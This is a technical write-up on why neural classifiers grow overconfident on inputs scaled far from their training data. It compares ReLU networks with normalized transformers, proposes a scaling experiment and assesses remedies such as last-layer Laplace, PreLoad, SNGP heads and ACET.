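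If the constant-guess hypothesis held for all strange images, networks would have been unsure about the brightened and clipped noise images of Hein and colleagues, but they were more than 95% confident on almost all of them. So although networks commonly drift towards a constant answer under the kinds of change in the study, users can't rely on this for every strange image.

The explanation must change to apply to transformers, because the final normalization undoes any shrinking of the residual stream vector. The prediction could still approach a constant if the biases and position vectors dominated that vector's direction, but scaling up the input reduces their influence on it.

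### A direct test of confidence along a ray

A direct experiment would be to multiply a trained vision transformer's input by increasingly large numbers and record its logits. The basic version needs no new training, and one graphics card would be enough.

The inputs should include about 1,000 each of ordinary test images, images from an unrelated dataset and uniform noise images, which would keep the standard error of any percentage to at most 1.6 points. α should multiply the numbers that enter the patch embedding, after all preprocessing, so that preprocessing can't clip them or divide α out. The experiment should use thirteen values of α from 1 to 1,000,000, each about 3.16 times the previous one. The calculation should use 64-bit numbers, because with 32 bits the layers' additions would lose most of their digits at the largest values of α.

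At every α, the experiment should record:

- all the logits, since confidence rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic once the gap exceeds about 17;
- the predicted class and its probability;
- the length of the residual stream just before the final normalization;
- the angle between the normalized vector r and its value at the previous α, which shows whether the limit has begun.

The most useful plot shows the logarithm of the gap between the two highest logits against the logarithm of α. A slope of 1 means the gap grows in proportion to α, and a slope of 0 means the gap no longer changes as α grows.

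| Hypothesis | Gap between the two highest logits | Confidence far out |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves like a ReLU network | Slope 1 to the end of the range | Tends to 1 on almost every ray |
| Normalization makes the prediction settle | Slope 0 beyond some α | Settles at a value that differs between rays |
| Large constants hide the normalization | Slope near 1 at first, then 0 | Can come close to 1 before it settles |
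| Predictions return to the best constant answer | Shrinks to 0 if all classes are equally common | About 1/K on every ray, for K classes |

A convolutional ReLU network should be tested the same way to check the method. If its slope doesn't approach 1, the code is probably still normalizing or clipping the input.

Retraining variants of the transformer without a final normalization would test the derivation. A pre-norm model that averages its patches should show a slope of 1, while a model that reads from a class token should still settle. Another prediction can be tested without retraining. In a class-token model that encodes position only by adding vectors to the patches, shuffling an image's patches should change the prediction at α = 1 but hardly at all at α = 1,000,000. If shuffling still matters at that scale, either the derivation is wrong or the limit begins even farther out.

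For tabular data, the experiment could scale a single column. For time series, it should use a classifier that doesn't normalize each series.

Results at α = 1,000,000 would test the theory, but we would learn little from them about photographs. A second run should therefore multiply the raw pixel values by α and set any value above 1 to 1, as Hein and colleagues did. For each type of image, the results should include how often confidence exceeds 95%, next to the same figure for ordinary test images. Even if a transformer's gap settles on every ray in the first test, the transformer could still be overconfident on these clipped images.

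## Which remedies for ReLU overconfidence keep their guarantee in a transformer?

Several remedies for ReLU overconfidence depend on the length of the features, the vector φ(x) that the readout turns into logits. In a ReLU network, φ(αx) normally grows in proportion to α, and the remedies use this growth to raise the model's uncertainty or the logit of a "none of these" class. In a transformer, the readout receives r, whose length the final normalization limits, so the remedies can't rely on that growth. They are also less necessary. Rashid and colleagues remark that networks with layer normalization don't become arbitrarily confident far from the data, because every layer after the normalization stays bounded. This is true of a final normalization, but not of one that a skip connection bypasses. Rashid and colleagues add that batch normalization doesn't give the same guarantee, because it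 bounds the logits only on the training set.

### A Gaussian over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, treat the trained weights as uncertain. With two classes, a single number w·φ(x) serves as the logit gap. They replace w with a Gaussian distribution that has the trained weights μ as its mean and a covariance matrix Σ. The gap then has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives approximately the sigmoid of

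m / √(1 + πv/8)

The divisor is positive, so the predicted class never changes. A Laplace approximation computes Σ from the curvature of the training loss at μ, without retraining. It also needs a prior variance σ₀², which measures the uncertainty in each weight before any data. The variance stays at σ₀² in directions that the training features don't cover and shrinks in the others.

Far out on a ray in a ReLU network, m grows like α and v like α², so the square root grows as fast as m and the ratio levels off. With m = 2α and v = α², the corrected confidence still rises with α, from 0.845 at α = 1 to 0.959 at α = 10, but it levels off at 0.961, while the uncorrected confidence tends to 1.

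Theorem 2.4 gives a ceiling on the limit, the sigmoid of

‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The ceiling can be uselessly high. If ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 0.01, it is 1 minus about 10⁻¹⁴. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far away, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on the training data. Their theory covers only two classes, though they report experiments with more.

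The ceiling doesn't depend on ReLU. For any feature vector, |m| is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and v is at least λ‖φ‖², so the corrected gap is at most

‖μ‖‖φ‖ / √(1 + πλ‖φ‖²/8)

which is below the theorem's value however long φ is. The guarantee therefore carries over to a transformer and holds for every input. But confidence there already had a ceiling, and the correction only lowers it.

However, the uncertainty no longer grows without limit, because v cannot exceed σ₀²R² if no normalized vector is longer than R. The table shows the largest possible effect at width 768, with a normalization gain of 1, on two classes whose gap is at its maximum of 13.9.

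| Prior variance σ₀² | Largest possible v | Corrected gap | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 12.1 | 0.999995 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 768 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The correction reaches this size only if r points in a direction that the training features don't cover. As an input moves out along a ray, r converges, and so do m and v. If the limit of r resembles a training vector, v is small and the model stays confident. Last-layer Laplace can therefore reduce a transformer's confidence when r points in an unfamiliar direction, but the confidence is almost the same at α = 10,000 as at α = 1,000,000.

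### A Gaussian over all the weights

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar ceiling for a Gaussian over every weight in a ReLU network. They approximate the network as linear in its weights, which gives

v = gᵀΣg

where g is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the weights. Suppose that all weights have the same prior variance σ₀² and that the data can only reduce it, as the usual approximations to the curvature ensure. Then v is at most σ₀²‖g‖². The squared length of g is the tangent kernel Θ(x, x), which Ziomek and colleagues bound by a constant C for networks with a LayerNorm. Hence

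v ≤ σ₀²C

for every input. This is an inference from the two papers, not a published theorem. It covers only the infinitely wide networks in the kernel theorem and its extension, not a standard pre-norm transformer.

For a pre-norm transformer of ordinary size that reads from a growing position, the gradient can be worked out directly:

- The gradient for the readout weights is r, which has bounded length.
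- A small change in the embedding matrix shifts the residual stream by an amount proportional to α. The final normalization divides this by a length that also grows like α, so the effect stays bounded.
- A small change in an attention or MLP weight shifts the stream by a bounded amount, and the division makes the effect fade like 1/α.

Uncertainty about the attention and MLP weights therefore adds a variance that falls as 1/α². When α is large enough, only the variance from uncertainty about the embedding, the final normalization and the readout remains.

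This is a problem for methods that model uncertainty only inside the sublayers. LoRA fine-tunes a large model by training small low-rank matrices alongside its frozen weights. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Laplace approximation over just these matrices. If the matrices are only in the attention and MLP sublayers, the correction disappears along the ray, where a user would want it to be largest. This matters for image patches and sensor readings, not text tokens.

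A newer method, presented in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. It leaves the weights fixed and makes the activation functions uncertain. It runs the training data through the trained network, stores the inputs to selected activation functions, and compresses them into a smaller set of representative points. For a new input, each of these functions returns its usual value and a variance that rises with distance from the stored points. The method computes this variance from the 50 nearest points and passes it forward through the network. In tests that included language models, it matched or outperformed strong methods of the same kind at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

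The variance of such an activation can't exceed its prior value, which is constant if the method measures similarity by distance alone. In a ReLU network, m would then grow while v levelled off, and confidence would still tend to 1. In a pre-norm transformer, the final normalization would keep confidence below 1, but it would also shrink the variance from the sublayers in proportion to 1/α². That scaling assumes the method treats normalization like other nonlinear functions, multiplying the variance by the square of the local slope.

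### An extra class for far-away inputs

PreLoad, the method of Rashid and colleagues, adds a class that means "none of these". Its logit is

z = Σⱼ cⱼφⱼ² + b

where every weight cⱼ is positive. Along a ray in a ReLU network, the ordinary logits grow like α and this one like α², so it eventually overtakes them.

For example, if the extra class in the two-class network from the ReLU proof has the logit 0.01(u₁² + u₂²) − 3, its probability is 0.008 at α = 1 and 0.04 at α = 10. It overtakes class 1 at α ≈ 13 and has nearly all the probability by α = 100. The network can still be overconfident before α ≈ 13, since class 1 reaches a probability of 0.98 at α = 8.

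The paper proves that no original class's probability tends to 1, whatever the features (Theorem 4). It also proves that for a ReLU network and almost any input, the extra class wins far enough out (Theorem 6). As printed, Theorem 6 requires the matrix that computes the features to give each one a different value. Features that end in a ReLU break this condition whenever two units are off, because both values are then zero. This doesn't affect the conclusion in practice, because the proof needs only one feature that keeps growing.

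Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. In the tests on inputs far from the training data, which standard ReLU classifiers had failed, PreLoad classified none of the inputs as familiar on any of the five datasets. An ordinary extra class without the squares had average error rates between 0% and 100%, depending on the dataset and the type of input. The reliable result therefore depends on the squares, not just the training images. All the networks were convolutional, and the paper leaves language models to future work.

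When the features are normalized, their squares cannot grow without bound. After RMSNorm with a gain of 1, the squared entries of r always add up to the width d, ignoring ε. If all the weights cⱼ are equal, the extra logit is the same for every input. If they differ, it lies between d times the smallest weight and d times the largest, with b added to both bounds. The extra class can still learn to recognise unfamiliar directions from its training images, but it cannot win through unbounded growth of its logit. Theorem 4 remains true, although normalization alone already ensures its conclusion.

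### Taking the features before normalization

The residual stream h still grows before the final normalization, provided that the model reads from a position whose embedding grows. If an extra class computed its logit from h, that logit would grow like α² while the ordinary logits stayed bounded, so the class's probability would tend to 1. The extra logit no longer has to grow quadratically, because even one that grew like ln ‖h‖ would eventually exceed the ordinary logits.

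The worked example with the stream α(3, 4) + (5, 0) shows the difference when we add an extra logit equal to 0.001 times the sum of the squared entries, minus 2.

| α | Probability of the extra class, using normalized features | Probability of the extra class, using the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.009 | Almost exactly 1 |

This change restores the guarantee only for some designs. In a pre-norm model, a class token's stream stays bounded, so the extra class would have to be computed from the patches instead. In a post-norm model, every sublayer after the first normalization receives bounded vectors, so the extra class would have to be computed from the stream before that normalization. If preprocessing divides out the input's scale, no later layer can recover it.

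The residual stream can also have a large norm when the input is not far from the training data. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* warns that pre-norm layers may amplify differences between inputs, and proves that also normalizing each sublayer's output limits this amplification, up to an additive constant. Since the method needs an input that itself has an unusually large norm, measuring that norm before the transformer processes the input would be a simpler safeguard. Neither approach would detect an unfamiliar input with an ordinary norm.

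A method that detects far-away inputs perfectly can still do badly on closer ones. Rashid and colleagues also tested a method that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features. It made no errors on the far-away inputs, but for a network trained on MNIST it accepted 47.7% of unfamiliar images of ordinary size, compared with 10.9% for the standard network.

### Gaussian-process heads

SNGP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the final linear layer with a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training examples and becomes less certain when none are nearby. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains the other part of the method, spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. This is meant to keep inputs that are far from the training data far away in feature space, where the Gaussian process can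 respond to the distance.

A common measure of similarity between feature vectors h and h′ is

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far a training example's influence reaches. If each logit is a weighted sum of these similarities, the head is a radial basis function network on the features. It then has the guarantee that Hein and colleagues proved for such networks, provided that the features keep moving away from the training vectors.

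Working versions of the head replace the exact similarities with random cosines. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, give the formula as

logits = √(2/M) cos(Wh + b) β

with fixed random numbers in W and b, and M = 1,024 cosines. Cosines never fade. If h grows along a ray, each logit normally keeps oscillating, and its typical size is ‖β‖/√M, where ‖β‖ is the length of that class's column of weights. For two classes whose columns differ by a vector of length 64, the typical gap is 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. SNGP's variance correction can reduce this, but the variance is also bounded because it comes from the same cosines. The supplement's claim that the head returns equal probabilities on unfamiliar inputs comes without a proof, and the formula doesn't guarantee it.

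In a transformer that normalizes before the head, features can't get arbitrarily far from the training features, because two vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart. But a head with a short length scale ℓ can still give uncertain predictions. At width 768 and ℓ = 2, the setting Ye and colleagues use, the similarity between two normalized vectors drops to 0.01 at an angle of about 13 degrees. An exact head would therefore have little evidence for any class in directions more than about 13 degrees from all training vectors. As with last-layer Laplace, the result depends on the direction the ray approaches, not on how far the input has moved.

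Ye and colleagues want the network to preserve distances in both directions:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above 0. The upper bound stops the output from changing too fast, and the lower bound keeps different inputs apart. Bounded features can't satisfy the lower bound for all inputs. At width 768, with L₁ = 0.1, it fails once two inputs are more than 554 apart. Two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 are at most 388 apart, so this argument doesn't exclude a lower bound on real images.

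What the paper proves is only an upper bound. Its transformer, LRFormer, replaces the attention score with

−a‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / (‖Q‖‖X‖)

where a is a constant and the divisor contains measures of the size of the queries and of the inputs. Multiplying all the inputs by α leaves the score unchanged, so attention no longer settles on one position. Each sublayer ends with LayerNorm. The bound for one LayerNorm is the largest gain times the width, divided by √ε. At width 768, with a gain of 1 and ε at 10⁻⁵, this is about 243,000. Twelve layers with two LayerNorms each multiply the bound to more than 10¹²⁹, which doesn't limit the output in any useful way. The formula for a whole layer also counts only changes in the attention weights and leaves out the value matrix. If a is zero, attention simply averages the values, and its output still changes with the input, but the formula assigns this change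 a size of zero.

The experiments are more informative. Ye and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested whether the models were less certain about images of house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the probability that a model is less certain about a random SVHN image than about a random image from its own CIFAR dataset.

| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
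|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Transformer with SNGP | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| LRFormer | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Both remedies helped, although on CIFAR-10 the error margins of SNGP and LRFormer overlap. But the test uses SVHN images, which have unfamiliar content and ordinary pixel values, so it doesn't show what happens as the input grows.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tested whether spectral normalization preserves distances between inputs. Spectral normalization raised the rank correlation between distances before and after the network by 0.21 on average, and by at least 0.15 in each of eight methods. However, the test included only the closest quarter of input pairs, and a guarantee far from the data concerns the most distant pairs.

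A head with exact similarities could have the full guarantee in a pre-norm transformer if it took the residual stream h as its input before the final normalization. Along almost every ray, ‖h‖ would grow without limit, so h would move arbitrarily far from every training vector and all class probabilities would become equal. The network wouldn't need to preserve distances in general. This follows from the formulas, but Ye and colleagues didn't test it.

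### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, a remedy that doesn't use the network's structure. It fills half of each training batch with noise images. For each noise image, it searches nearby images for the one on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to have low confidence on that image.

The table compares ACET's results with those of normal training. α is again the median factor at which noise images reached 99.9% confidence, and the last two columns give the share of clipped images that still received over 95% confidence.

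| Dataset | α, normal training | α, ACET | Clipped images, normal training | Clipped images, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET, which trains a network directly against overconfidence, worked well on valid images, but Hein and colleagues conclude that no such training can prevent a ReLU network from being overconfident far from its training data.

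A transformer with a final normalization could benefit more. Its prediction levels off as α grows along each ray, so if training makes its confidence low at an α where the prediction has already leveled off, its confidence stays low at every larger α on that ray. This would require training noise scaled far beyond ordinary image brightness.

No training method can keep every ray free of overconfidence in a pre-norm transformer if the model reads its output from the position whose patch is scaled up and its embedding matrix E can produce any vector of the residual stream's width. Suppose such a model labels a photograph "dog" with 99.9% confidence, and let h be the residual stream at the readout position before the final normalization. Some patch x satisfies Ex = h. When the patch at the readout position is αx, the normalized stream tends to Norm(h) as α grows. The readout received this same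 vector for the photograph, so the model's confidence in "dog" tends to 99.9% along that ray.

The base Vision Transformer's patch embedding is a 768 by 768 matrix, so it almost certainly meets the condition on E. The argument doesn't apply to the model itself, because its prediction is computed from a class token, but it would apply to a version that averages its patches before normalizing. The input x may need negative values, which are possible after preprocessing but not in an image file.

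The table lists what each remedy's argument needs and whether a transformer with a final normalization provides it.

| Remedy | What its proof needs | Does a transformer supply it? | Evidence on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Positive variance in every direction; growing features make the ceiling matter | Yes, but normalization already keeps confidence below 1, and the variance stops growing | Bergna and colleagues test a related method on language models |
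| Gaussian over all weights | In a ReLU network, a gradient that grows with the input | No, the gradient stays bounded when the model reads from a growing position | A LoRA version exists for language models, but its tokens can't be scaled |
| Extra class with squared features | Features that grow without limit | Not after the final normalization; before it, yes, at a growing position | None in the tests by Rashid and colleagues, which used convolutional networks |
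| Gaussian-process head | Exact similarities, and features that leave all training vectors behind | Not after the final normalization; before it, yes, at a growing position | Ye and colleagues found better detection of unfamiliar images at ordinary scale |
| Training on noise (ACET) | No proof; it relies on training | Nothing prevents its use, but some rays can stay confident | None in the tests by Hein and colleagues, which used convolutional networks |
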